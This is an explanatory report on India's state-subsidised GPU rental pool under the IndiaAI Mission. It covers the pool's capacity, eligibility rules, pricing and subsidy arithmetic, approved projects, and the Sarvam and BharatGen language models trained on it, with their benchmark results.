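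Another way to compare is to ask how long the pool would take to train a known model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from 2025. At 40% of peak speed, the times would be roughly:

| Computing | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 H100s | 5 months | 10 years |
| The whole pool, as one machine (44,900 H100-equivalents) | 2 weeks | 11 months |

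A single large allotment is therefore enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 within half a year. Because methods have improved since 2023, a developer could now get a stronger model from the same amount of computing. Matching the scale of a leading model from 2025 would take longer than the chips would stay useful. The second row is only theoretical, because the pool cannot work as one machine.

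The companies' orders for 2027 and 2028 are bigger still. Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs over those two years, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The Indian pool has less than 2% as many chips, and most of Amazon's will be faster.

Indian companies have also announced private clusters that would dwarf the pool, though most are still plans:

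- Yotta was preparing in August 2026 to order 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, the generation before. It planned to open the data centre for them in Delhi between May and August 2027.
- AM Intelligence, a sister company of the renewable-energy producer Greenko, placed a binding order for 9,000 Vera Rubin systems, according to Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026). This is part of an $8 billion plan for one gigawatt of computing.
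- Reliance is planning a one-gigawatt data centre in Jamnagar with Nvidia chips. The engineering group Larsen & Toubro has announced a joint venture with Nvidia for another site on that scale, as Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) reported.

A gigawatt can run roughly half a million GPUs of the B200's generation. Yotta's order alone would match the computing power of more than 200,000 H100s even if each chip were only as fast as a B200, and Vera Rubin chips are faster. Sunil Gupta, Yotta's chief executive, said the 50,000 Vera Rubins would cost about $7.5 billion including networking, which is six times the Mission's total budget.

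Yotta had earlier promised to spend more than $2 billion on over 20,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia is to run its own cloud service inside that cluster, under a four-year deal worth over $1 billion. Private clusters in India don't necessarily add to what Indian startups can rent, because a foreign customer may book the chips first. Some privately owned chips could still reach the pool. Yotta has offered 17,000 of Nvidia's B300s in the fourth round of the tender, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. If IndiaAI accepted them all, they would add nearly 39,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as the pool has now.

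### Public computing in other countries

Governments elsewhere have mostly bought their own machines, so a fair comparison has to separate state-owned chips from those that companies offer for rent. India has few state-owned chips. In February 2025, MeitY told Parliament about AIRAWAT, PARAM Siddhi-AI, which has 336 A100s, and 1,132 GPUs at various stages of commissioning under the National Supercomputing Mission, fewer than 1,800 GPUs altogether. The supercomputing programme, which began in 2015, had deployed 40 machines by October 2026, according to *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research* (Mehta, 2026), but it serves weather forecasting and other sciences as well as AI. The government has also ordered a state-owned AI system of about 1.1 exaFLOPS, equivalent to about 1,100 H100s if that is a 16-bit rate without sparsity.

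| System or scheme | Chips | Who owns them | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI pool, March 2026 | 38,231 | Private companies | 23,500 to 44,900 |
| Indian state machines, early 2025 | About 1,800 | Public bodies | About 600 |
| JUPITER, Germany (EU) | About 24,000 | Public bodies | About 24,000 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | Public bodies | About 5,400 |
| Frontier, US | About 38,000 | Public bodies | About 15,000 |
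| South Korea's 2025 purchase | About 13,000 | Bought with public money | About 26,000 |

Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has almost exactly as many AI chips as the Indian pool. Its AMD chips are older, so together they have only about a third of the computing power in the most generous estimate for the pool. But Frontier is one machine, and a research team can use thousands of its chips at once. The same is true of JUPITER, which the EU and Germany opened in 2025. Its 24,000 Nvidia chips have about half the computing power in that estimate, but it can train far larger models than any cluster in the pool.

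The United States also has a scheme more like India's. Since January 2024, the National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers time on government supercomputers and on computing donated by technology companies. It has no single pool of GPUs to compare with India's 38,231, and it mainly serves researchers and teachers, whereas India also subsidises startups.

South Korea may be the most useful comparison, because its government also wants to supply domestic AI companies. It used its 2025 budget to buy about 10,000 B200s and 3,000 H200s, which cloud companies such as Naver run for it. That is a third as many chips as India announced, but they provide more than half as much computing power as India's on the generous estimate, and about the same amount if Yotta's B200s are missing. South Korea had to pay for the hardware upfront, whereas India pays only for the hours used.

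Plans are larger than existing stocks almost everywhere:

- Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 of them for the government's own projects.
- The US Department of Energy announced a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips that month, to be built at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.
- The UK aims to expand its public AI computing twentyfold between 2025 and 2030.
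- In Japan, a consortium led by SoftBank announced in July 2026 that it would buy 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI model for robots, as Business Standard reported. It plans to use nearly three quarters as many chips as India's whole pool for one project, and each of them is several generations newer than an A100.

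## Who can rent a GPU from the pool, and what does it cost?

Startups, small firms, researchers, students and government bodies can apply if they can show some background in AI. With the full 40% subsidy, an H100 costs about ₹92 an hour, which is more than the ₹65 that ministers usually quote but about a third of the price abroad. Users and analysts complain mostly about eligibility, the wait for approval and how long a user can keep the chips.

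### Who qualifies

IndiaAI's eligibility rules depend on the type of applicant. A startup needs recognition from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is open to companies no more than ten years old whose turnover has never exceeded ₹100 crore in a year. It must also have experience in AI, and either annual revenue of ₹50 lakh (about $52,000) or ₹1 crore in funding. The department usually issues its certificate within two working days, so the revenue or funding requirement is harder to meet, and it excludes founders who have only an idea and some savings. Early-stage startups, which had 30 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, presumably face an easier test, since the government counts them separately.

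An established researcher can qualify in any of three ways:

- an h-index of at least 5, which means five papers with at least five citations each
- at least 150 citations in total
- a paper in an AI or related journal with an impact factor above 2.5 (roughly, the average number of citations that the journal's recent papers receive in a year)

Most computer science professors would qualify, but a younger researcher might not, because much of the best AI research appears at conferences, which don't have impact factors. Students can apply if they have either an IndiaAI fellowship or both AI projects and a suitable academic background.

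Some applicants also need a letter of support. People with four years' experience in AI must get theirs from IndiaAI's chief executive or a civil servant of at least joint secretary rank. IndiaAI also accepts letters from an organisation's director or another authorised officer, and most government bodies probably apply this way.

Observers disagree about whom the scheme should favour. Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE told Singh that a first-come, first-served system could favour institutions that already know how to write proposals. He would give researchers in language technology and safety a basic allotment with very little paperwork, and give startups more computing as they showed results. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, would instead concentrate the subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much in building frontier models. Government bodies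 have more projects than any other group, which is consistent with Subbarao's concern, though they may simply have applied more often.

### From registration to the first GPU-hour

Suppose a startup wants to fine-tune a language model on one server with eight H100s. Its founder logs in to the compute portal with a government digital identity, such as DigiLocker, and uploads the company's certificates for officials to check. The company then submits a subsidy request along with a proposal that includes its technical approach, expected impact and a draft bill based on the official price list.

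IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours and sends larger ones to its Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee (PMEC). A user could run eight GPUs around the clock for 26 days (4,992 GPU-hours) without the committee's approval, but would need it to run them for 30 days (5,760 GPU-hours).

Applicants submit requests between the 1st and the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes the names of approved users on the 10th of the following month. A startup that misses the 25 March deadline by a day must wait until 1 April to apply and until 10 May for an answer, a delay of about six and a half weeks. Even small requests may have to wait for the monthly cycle, since the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) describes their automatic approvals as monthly.

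The startup chooses a chip and a rental period but has less say over the provider, because the lowest bidder for that chip gets the order first. The approval lapses if the startup doesn't start using the GPUs within 30 days. The startup pays its share of the bill directly to the provider and contacts the provider when something breaks.

The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, argues that this system replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one. It would prefer to give users vouchers for any cloud company that meets common technical standards, provided the users publish the models and datasets they make. Vouchers would let a startup move between providers and start work sooner. But officials would still have to decide who deserved one, and the publication rule might put off companies that hope to sell their models.

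### What the providers charge

The table gives the L1 rates (the lowest bids) in October 2026 for renting a single chip, rounded to the nearest rupee per hour. They come from IndiaAI's *Price Calculator*. The last column shows the on-demand rate (the hourly price without a longer commitment) minus 40%.

| Chip | On demand | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | On demand less 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
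| Nvidia L4 | ₹45 | ₹29 | ₹27 | ₹24 | ₹27 |
| Nvidia L40S | ₹68 | ₹50 | ₹50 | ₹45 | ₹41 |
| Google Trillium TPU | ₹115 | ₹112 | ₹103 | ₹88 | ₹69 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | ₹136 | ₹89 | ₹86 | ₹81 | ₹82 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | ₹140 | ₹135 | ₹118 | ₹100 | ₹84 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | ₹153 | ₹134 | ₹125 | ₹117 | ₹92 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | ₹165 | ₹162 | ₹148 | ₹101 |
| Nvidia B200 SXM | ₹291 | ₹277 | ₹264 | ₹251 | ₹174 |
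| Nvidia B300 SXM | ₹351 | ₹342 | ₹333 | ₹320 | ₹211 |

Longer reservations have lower hourly rates, but the user pays for every hour, even when the GPU is idle. Reserving an H100 for one month costs less than renting it on demand only if the user would otherwise rent it for more than 88% of the month. For a 12-month reservation, the threshold is 76% of the year. On-demand rental is therefore cheaper for a team that runs experiments only during office hours.

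For the startup with eight H100s, 26 days on demand would cost ₹7.64 lakh, or ₹4.58 lakh with the full subsidy. A one-month reservation would cost ₹4.63 lakh with the same subsidy. The extra four days add only about ₹5,000, but they put the request over the 5,000-hour limit, so it would join the committee's queue. Storage is extra in both cases.

Some of the prices are odd because each one depends on who bid for that category. The H200 is cheaper than the H100 although it has more memory. The slower PCIe version of the H100 costs ₹252, 65% more than the SXM version.

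These oddities can mislead an inexperienced applicant. For reading scanned documents in bulk, IndiaAI's user guide recommends a server with eight 40 GB A100s, which costs ₹3,176 an hour. A server with eight 80 GB A100s has twice the memory and costs about a third as much, at ₹1,087 an hour. If a user followed the recommendation, the state could pay 40% of the difference.

### How ₹115 becomes ₹65

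The subsidy comes off the L1 rate. When the first prices came out in January 2025, IndiaAI (2025) announced that eligible users would get a "further reduced price" because the Mission would bear up to 40% of the cost. Two months later, MeitY told the Rajya Sabha that the average L1 rate was ₹115 and that the government would also pay 40% for eligible users.

| | H100 SXM, on demand | Average rate, March 2025 |
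|---|---|---|
| L1 rate, which the provider receives | ₹153 | ₹115 |
| State's share at 40% | ₹61 | ₹46 |
| User's share | ₹92 | ₹69 |

The average comes out slightly above the official ₹65, which would require an average L1 rate of about ₹108. Later bidders cut many of the rates by exactly 10%, so an average of ₹65 is plausible. When the portal launched, Ashwini Vaishnaw gave a figure of ₹67. Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal* reported this as the lowest price, but it was much more likely an average too, since an L4 cost far less.

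It is less clear which prices the ₹65 average is based on. Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha in 2025 that it covered the range of GPUs and that H100s had a separate price, according to SiliconIndia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. The underlying ₹115 figure appears to be a simple average of the price list, not weighted by how many of each chip the pool has. Averaging the single-chip rates of January 2025 over all four rental periods gives roughly ₹120.

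The average on-demand rate in October 2026, weighted by the number of each chip in the pool, is about ₹169, or ₹101 after the full subsidy. If every user reserved chips for a year, the average would fall to about ₹80 after the subsidy. The B200s, which cost nearly twice as much as H100s, raise the average a great deal.

The ₹65 average is a reasonable guide to what a startup would pay per hour for a good chip if it reserves one for a year. After the full subsidy, an H200 reserved for 12 months costs ₹60 an hour, and an H100 SXM costs ₹70. The average is a poor guide to the price of a week on an H100. At on-demand rates, the subsidy brings the L4, the L40S, Intel's Gaudi 2 and Amazon's Inferentia below ₹65, but no H100, H200 or B200.

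The L1 rate is the provider's own bid, before any subsidy. The provider receives all of it, partly from the user and partly from the government. If the government stopped paying its share, the user's bill would rise, but the L1 rate would not. Several accounts confuse the L1 rate with the subsidised one. In October 2026, an official told Business Standard that providers could not offer L1 prices to foreign customers "since that is subsidised by the government". Providers would want to charge foreign customers more simply because their L1 bids were so low.

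Competitive bidding accounts for only the first part of the reduction to ₹65, so Subbarao was wrong to credit the rate to bidding. Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) gives a range of ₹65 to ₹92 for subsidised access, which seems to combine the official average with the subsidised price of an H100. The B200 and B300 cost far more than ₹92.

Officials can approve less than the 40% maximum. But Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Singh that the state typically covers 40 to 60% of costs. He may have been including companies that build foundation models. The state can pay their whole computing bill, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

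At the AI Impact Summit, S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at MeitY, said that the government had chosen to subsidise access to computing instead of data centres, and had in effect "underwritten the market" (Outlook Business, *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*). That overstates the government's role, since providers have so far borne the risk of idle chips.

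### How the price compares with the market

The H100 is the easiest chip to compare on price because many companies rent it. The foreign prices below use an exchange rate of about ₹97 to the dollar.

| One H100 for one hour | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI pool, on demand with full subsidy | October 2026 | ₹92 |
| IndiaAI pool, on-demand L1 rate | October 2026 | ₹153 |
| AceCloud, monthly plan | June 2026 | ₹250 |
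| Specialist cloud companies, actual rentals | Mid-October 2026 | ₹266 |
| 34 providers, median advertised price | 12–18 October 2026 | ₹342 |
| E2E Networks, on-demand list price | June 2026 | ₹387 |

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports the two October market prices, $2.74 for actual rentals and $3.53 for advertised ones. The pool's L1 rate is 42% below the actual rental price before the subsidy, and the user's price after the subsidy is about a third of the actual rental price. The Press Information Bureau's claim that the pool costs users nearly a third of the global average therefore holds for the H100, although the Bureau was referring to the ₹65 rate.

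The gap is similar within India. AceCloud, an Indian cloud company, charges ₹1.8 lakh a month before tax for an H100 in Noida, or ₹250 an hour, compared with the pool's one-month rate of ₹134. E2E Networks offers the clearest comparison because it set the pool's first H100 price in January 2025. Its *Simple GPU pricing that scales with your AI ambitions* lists the same chip at $3.99 an hour for ordinary customers, about two and a half times the pool's L1 rate. Large customers can probably negotiate a discount, so the real difference may be smaller.

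The pool was cheap by either market price the government used, but the size of the stated discount depended on which one it chose. In the Press Information Bureau's January 2025 price list, a single H100 SXM cost ₹170 against a market price of ₹480, a discount of 65%. A server with eight of them also cost ₹170 per GPU, but the discount was 88% because the market price was listed as ₹1,401 per GPU. That much higher figure was probably Amazon's list price, since it also appears as the market price for a server from Locuz, an Amazon partner.

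Since then, market rents have risen while the pool's rates have fallen. The rental price of an H100 on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, as companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips turned to older ones (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, or about ₹923. The pool's on-demand rate for a B200 fell from ₹323 in March to ₹291 in October, less than a third of EconoTimes' figure.

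These low rates are very good for users but hard on providers. AceCloud puts the purchase price of an H100 in India at ₹28 lakh to ₹40 lakh. A provider that rents one out through the pool for a year at the 12-month rate takes in about ₹10.2 lakh, so it needs roughly three to four years to recover the price of the chip, not counting electricity, staff or the building. Its place on the list lasts only three years. A provider that can find customers outside the pool therefore has good reason to serve them first.

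Low prices don't attract every startup. In Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures said that many new companies with investors get free credits from cloud companies, so they can afford computing in their first year without the Mission. Founders and investors in the article complained more about waiting three or four months for GPUs than about price. Sheetal Lalwani, chief operating officer of the payments company Juspay, said suppliers had told the company to expect its GPUs in three to six months.

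In the same month, an official told the same newspaper that too few Indians wanted the pool's GPUs. Both accounts can be true, because a company like Juspay is probably too large to count as a startup under the pool's rules, and some of the complaints were about buying chips rather than renting them. For example, a robotics company that needs a GPU inside its machines gets little help from renting one in Mumbai.

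### How many projects have been approved?

On 22 July 2026, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the Mission had supported 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours, according to the news agency ANI. That was 47 more projects than Prasada had announced on 25 March. The Mission had added an average of just under three projects a week between the two announcements, slightly fewer than in the portal's first year.

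The average project has about 39,300 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs continuously for nearly seven months. That is almost eight times the limit for automatic approval. A few large projects probably account for much of the total, so a typical project may have far less.

The 93.18 lakh hours almost certainly leave out the biggest users. The government allotted 4,096 H100s to Sarvam AI for a project costing ₹246.71 crore, according to Outlook Business. Renting that many chips for six months at the then-current rate of ₹139 an hour would cost ₹246 crore and use 177 lakh GPU-hours. That would be nearly twice the total Vaishnaw announced for all 237 projects.

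The subsidy figures suggest the same thing. By May 2026, the Mission had allocated ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidies, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*. That would be more than ₹1,400 for each of the 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, about four times the full hourly price of the most expensive Nvidia chip in the table above. At the average L1 rate of ₹115, a 40% subsidy on those hours would be only about ₹43 crore. The most likely explanation is that the government counts foundation-model builders in the subsidy total but not in the GPU-hours, although it has not explained the difference.

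The number of users is also uncertain. The Takshashila Institution put it at just over 300 in February 2026, when the Mission had fewer than 200 approved projects. The portal's home page showed 197 "end users" that June. The higher number may include registered users without an approved project, or several people working on the same project. The home page may also have been out of date.

### Short leases and uncertain renewals

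Kate told Singh in June 2026 that a seven-day limit on leases "creates real operational risk" for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a small model may take only a few hours, but a larger run or a series of experiments can easily last more than a week. A team can save its progress and continue later, but if another user has taken the GPUs by then, the team has to wait or move its data and software to another machine.

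The seven-day limit can't apply to everyone, because IndiaAI also offers reservations of one, six and 12 months. IndiaAI doesn't mention the limit in its published answers to applicants, and it lists a separate duration for each project in its register of users. Outlook Respawn reported in July that the limit affects only "some fine-tuning workloads". It may be a condition that officials attach to certain small or on-demand allotments, or a provider's own rule.

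IndiaAI tells applicants how soon they must start but not how they can extend a project, so a startup whose work runs over may have to apply again. For a request above 5,000 GPU-hours, that could mean another wait of several weeks. Kate said that founders want predictable access more than cheaper chips, and that startups worry about sudden cost increases because they often promise their own customers a fixed price for a long period. A company that lost its subsidy at the end of a project would pay ₹153 instead of ₹92 for an on-demand H100 if it could stay at the L1 rate, and probably ₹250 or more if it had to leave the pool.

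The government doesn't seem to have answered these complaints directly. The change that might help most is its plan to buy five years of GPU time in advance. Officials described the purchase to Business Standard as a way to help providers attract investors, but it would also let the government offer longer leases.

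## What has been built with the subsidised computing?

The most important product of the pool so far is a pair of language models that Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, released in early 2026. Both did well on Sarvam's own tests, especially in Indian languages, but scored below comparable open models in an outside test that April. BharatGen, a group of universities and institutes, has a much bigger award but launched a smaller model. There is very little evidence of what the other projects have achieved.

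### How the government chose the model builders

MeitY asked for proposals in January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the leading American ones at a much lower reported cost. The first call drew 67 proposals, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, and the total later passed 500. Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, said only 43 of these were for large language models, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*.

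Sarvam's proposal for a 70-billion-parameter model was the first to be selected, in April 2025. The next three winners were Soket (120 billion parameters), Gan.ai (70 billion) and Gnani.ai (a 14-billion-parameter voice model). By 13 February 2026, 12 teams had been selected, according to *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs* (2026), or about one proposal in forty.

In July 2026 the government raised the number to 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government identifies 20 indigenous AI model proposals under IndiaAI mission* (2026). The 12 large-model proposals are probably from the earlier 12 teams, with the eight small-model proposals added since. Several headlines called the 20 proposals "models", but a supported proposal may be far from becoming a working model.

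The winners keep the intellectual property in what they build, but Singh said the models would be open to the public, and Sarvam promised to publish its own under permissive licences. Outlook Business reported that this followed public pressure from people in the industry, including Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify. An open licence gives the public much of what ownership would, since anyone can download the model, change it and sell services based on it, but it doesn't oblige the company to publish its next model.

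The awards vary greatly in size. The largest is BharatGen's, which Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026) puts at ₹989 crore. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* gives a range of ₹900 crore to ₹988.6 crore, and other reports put it at ₹1,058.52 crore. At ₹989 crore, the award would be nearly a tenth of the Mission's budget and ten times Sarvam's subsidy.

### What Sarvam received

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023, after working together at AI4Bharat, a language-technology group at IIT Madras. The government allotted Sarvam 4,096 H100 GPUs from Yotta for about six months. This cost ₹246.72 crore, and a subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore (40%) of it.

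Over six months (4,380 hours), 4,096 GPUs provide 17.9 million GPU-hours, so the bill comes to about ₹138 per GPU-hour, almost exactly the L1 rate at the time. The award therefore paid only for computing at the ordinary tender price, not for salaries or data. With a 40% subsidy, Sarvam's share would be ₹83 per GPU-hour.

It is less clear who paid the remaining ₹148 crore. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, describes the full ₹246.72 crore as "financial and compute support". Other accounts mention only the 40%.

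The state's expected shareholding provides a clue. In return for its support, the government received compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must later turn into shares. Citing The Economic Times, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support* reported in June 2026 that they would probably become a holding of 1–2%. Sarvam was then raising $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, or about ₹14,550 crore. If the debentures convert at that valuation, the possible holdings are:

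| Amount converted into shares | State's holding |
|---|---|
| ₹98.68 crore (the subsidy) | 0.7% |
| ₹148.04 crore (the rest of the bill) | 1.0% |
| ₹246.72 crore (the whole bill) | 1.7% |

The subsidy alone would buy less than the reported range, so the state may have paid the whole bill, either treating 40% as a grant and taking debentures for the rest, or taking debentures for all of it. This is only an inference, and it could be wrong because such debentures often convert at a discount, which would give the state more shares for less money. If it is right, Sarvam got the computing for its main models in exchange for a very small part of the company.

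### How Sarvam's models work

Sarvam announced the models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It published their weights (the numbers that training produces) in early March. Sarvam had adapted its previous model, Sarvam-M, from one by the French company Mistral. It trained the new ones from scratch, entirely in India on the Mission's GPUs, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Business Today reported that 30 to 40 people worked on the models, about 15 of them in the core group.

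Both models use a mixture-of-experts design. Many of their layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for any one token. The smaller model has 32 billion and uses 2.4 billion. Both therefore need little computation for their size, although a computer still has to keep every expert in memory. At 16-bit precision, the larger model takes up 212 GB and needs at least three H100s.

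Long conversations also use a lot of memory, because the computer stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and uses them all to produce the next one. Sarvam 30B reduces the storage by having groups of the model's components share these numbers. Sarvam 105B compresses them with a method DeepSeek introduced. The larger model can handle 128,000 tokens at once and the smaller one 65,000.

Training had several stages:

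- In pre-training, the models learned to predict text. Sarvam used 16 trillion tokens for the 30B and 12 trillion for the 105B, including code, web pages, mathematics and a large amount of synthetic text. A substantial part of the data was in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages.
- In supervised fine-tuning, Sarvam trained them on good answers to difficult prompts, and on records of software agents using tools. It also wrote examples of risks specific to India for safety training.
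- In reinforcement learning, each model attempted a problem several times, software scored the attempts, and training made the better ones more likely. Sarvam concentrated on problems that the model solved some of the time, because a model learns little from those it always or never gets right.

Sarvam says it curated all its data in-house, but it took some prompts from open datasets, and NVIDIA lists its own Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used. "From scratch" means that Sarvam trained the parameters itself instead of starting from another company's model.

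A rough estimate from the published figures also suggests that pre-training used less than a tenth of the allotted 17.9 million GPU-hours. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. For the 105B, that comes to 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ operations, and for the 30B it is about 2 × 10²³. The total is around a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At 40% of their peak speed, 4,096 H100s could do it in a week. Even at half that speed, it would take them two weeks, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours.

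This is a surprisingly small share. Sarvam certainly used its GPUs for other things, such as trial runs to choose the mix of data. Synthetic text and reinforcement learning also need a lot of computing, because a model has to write out every example or attempt. Some of the chips arrived late. But these other uses and the delays would have to account for more than 16 million GPU-hours, and no breakdown seems to be public. Usage can't be worked out from the bill either, because reserved chips cost the same when idle.

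### How Sarvam's models score

Sarvam compared the 105B with three open models of similar size, all released between July and September 2025. The table gives a selection of Sarvam's own results, in per cent.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
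| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (customer service using tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 of the 14 tests that Sarvam published. It beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on five tests and lost to it on eight.

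The 30B did less well against models of its size. On GPQA Diamond it scored 66.5, compared with 73.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Sarvam gives the 30B's AIME 2025 score as 80.0 in a table and 88.3 in the text. The lower figure is probably right, since 88.3 is the larger model's score.

Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B-FP8*, which describes a compressed version of the 105B, says that the model stays "within a narrow margin of frontier models". That is generous, because the closed models Sarvam chose for comparison (Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet) were all from 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger ones by February 2026. Sarvam's model beat all three on a mathematics competition from February 2025 but was behind all three at repairing software.

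The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis was less impressed. Its Intelligence Index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding in one score. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published on 2 April, put each model below all four of the open models it named for comparison:

| Larger models | Score | Smaller models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
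| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 30B | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| **Sarvam 105B** | **18** | **Sarvam 30B** | **12** |

The two sets of results conflict most clearly over GLM-4.5-Air, which lost to Sarvam 105B on almost every test that Sarvam ran but scored five points higher on the index. This is partly because the tests differ. Five of Sarvam's 14 tests are in mathematics, one of Sarvam 105B's strengths, while Artificial Analysis also included coding tasks that require a model to operate a computer through typed commands. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of these tasks and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%. The outside results deserve more weight because Artificial Analysis tests every developer's models and had no product to promote.

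It also found that both models often gave wrong answers when they should have declined. On a knowledge test that subtracts points for wrong answers, the 105B model scored −60 and the 30B model scored −72, where zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. For a service that advises farmers or patients, this weakness is more serious than slightly lower mathematics scores.

The larger model did better on some tasks that require several steps and the use of tools, scoring 25 on Artificial Analysis' index of such work, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air (21) and INTELLECT-3 (20). Both new models were a clear improvement on Sarvam-M, which scored 8 on the main index. These are respectable results for a small team's first large models trained from scratch.

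There doesn't seem to be a direct comparison between Sarvam's model and the open models of late 2026. The model scored 18 on Artificial Analysis's index in April, but Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so that score can't be compared with newer ones, such as the 20 it gave in November to Inkling 2 Mini, from the American startup Thinking Machines. Open models improved a great deal during the year, though, and Sarvam's was already behind older rivals in April, so it is very likely further behind now.

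### How well they handle Indian languages

Indian languages are the main reason to build such a model in India, and Sarvam reports its best results in them. It wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 for general conversation and 20 each for mathematics, coding, and science and engineering. It then translated them into all 22 languages listed in the constitution, each in its own script and in the Latin letters that many Indians use when texting, which made 4,840 versions. Sarvam used Google's Gemini 3 to compare its model's answers with those of other models on fluency, correct use of language and script, usefulness and length.

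Sarvam 105B won 90% of these comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%. Margins that large probably reflect a real advantage, but Sarvam designed the test and chose the opponents. Translated English prompts may not resemble what people in Odisha or Manipur ask, and Gemini may be an unreliable judge of languages with little text online, such as Santali. A panel of native speakers would provide much better evidence. Artificial Analysis' published results for the two models don't include a separate score for Indian languages.

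Sarvam also has a cost advantage. Models designed mainly for English tend to break Indian words into many tokens. A model that needs six tokens for an Odia word does about three times as much work to write it as a model that needs two. According to Sarvam AI, its models need fewer tokens per word in Indian languages than other open models, with the biggest savings in languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Anyone can check this claim by counting tokens, without judging the models' answers.

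Sarvam's 30B model runs Samvaad, its service for automated conversations, and its 105B model runs a chat assistant called Indus. Sarvam is also working with the authority that issues Aadhaar identity numbers on a voice service in ten languages, which will run on the authority's own computers. The Press Information Bureau said in February 2026 that Sarvam's conversation products had handled more than 100 million interactions. The figure shows that organisations are using the products, but it doesn't measure whether callers got the help they needed, and much of the traffic must have come before the new models.

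### BharatGen, Gnani and Avataar

BharatGen launched Param2, a mixture-of-experts model that supports 22 Indian languages, at the same summit. It has 17 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as Sarvam 105B. IIT Bombay leads the project with eight partners, including the IITs in Madras, Kanpur and Kharagpur.

IMPRI describes Param2 as part of a path to a "mother model" with a trillion parameters, from which BharatGen could presumably derive smaller ones. Training a model of that size by the usual method would fill the memory of 200 H100s, before counting intermediate results.

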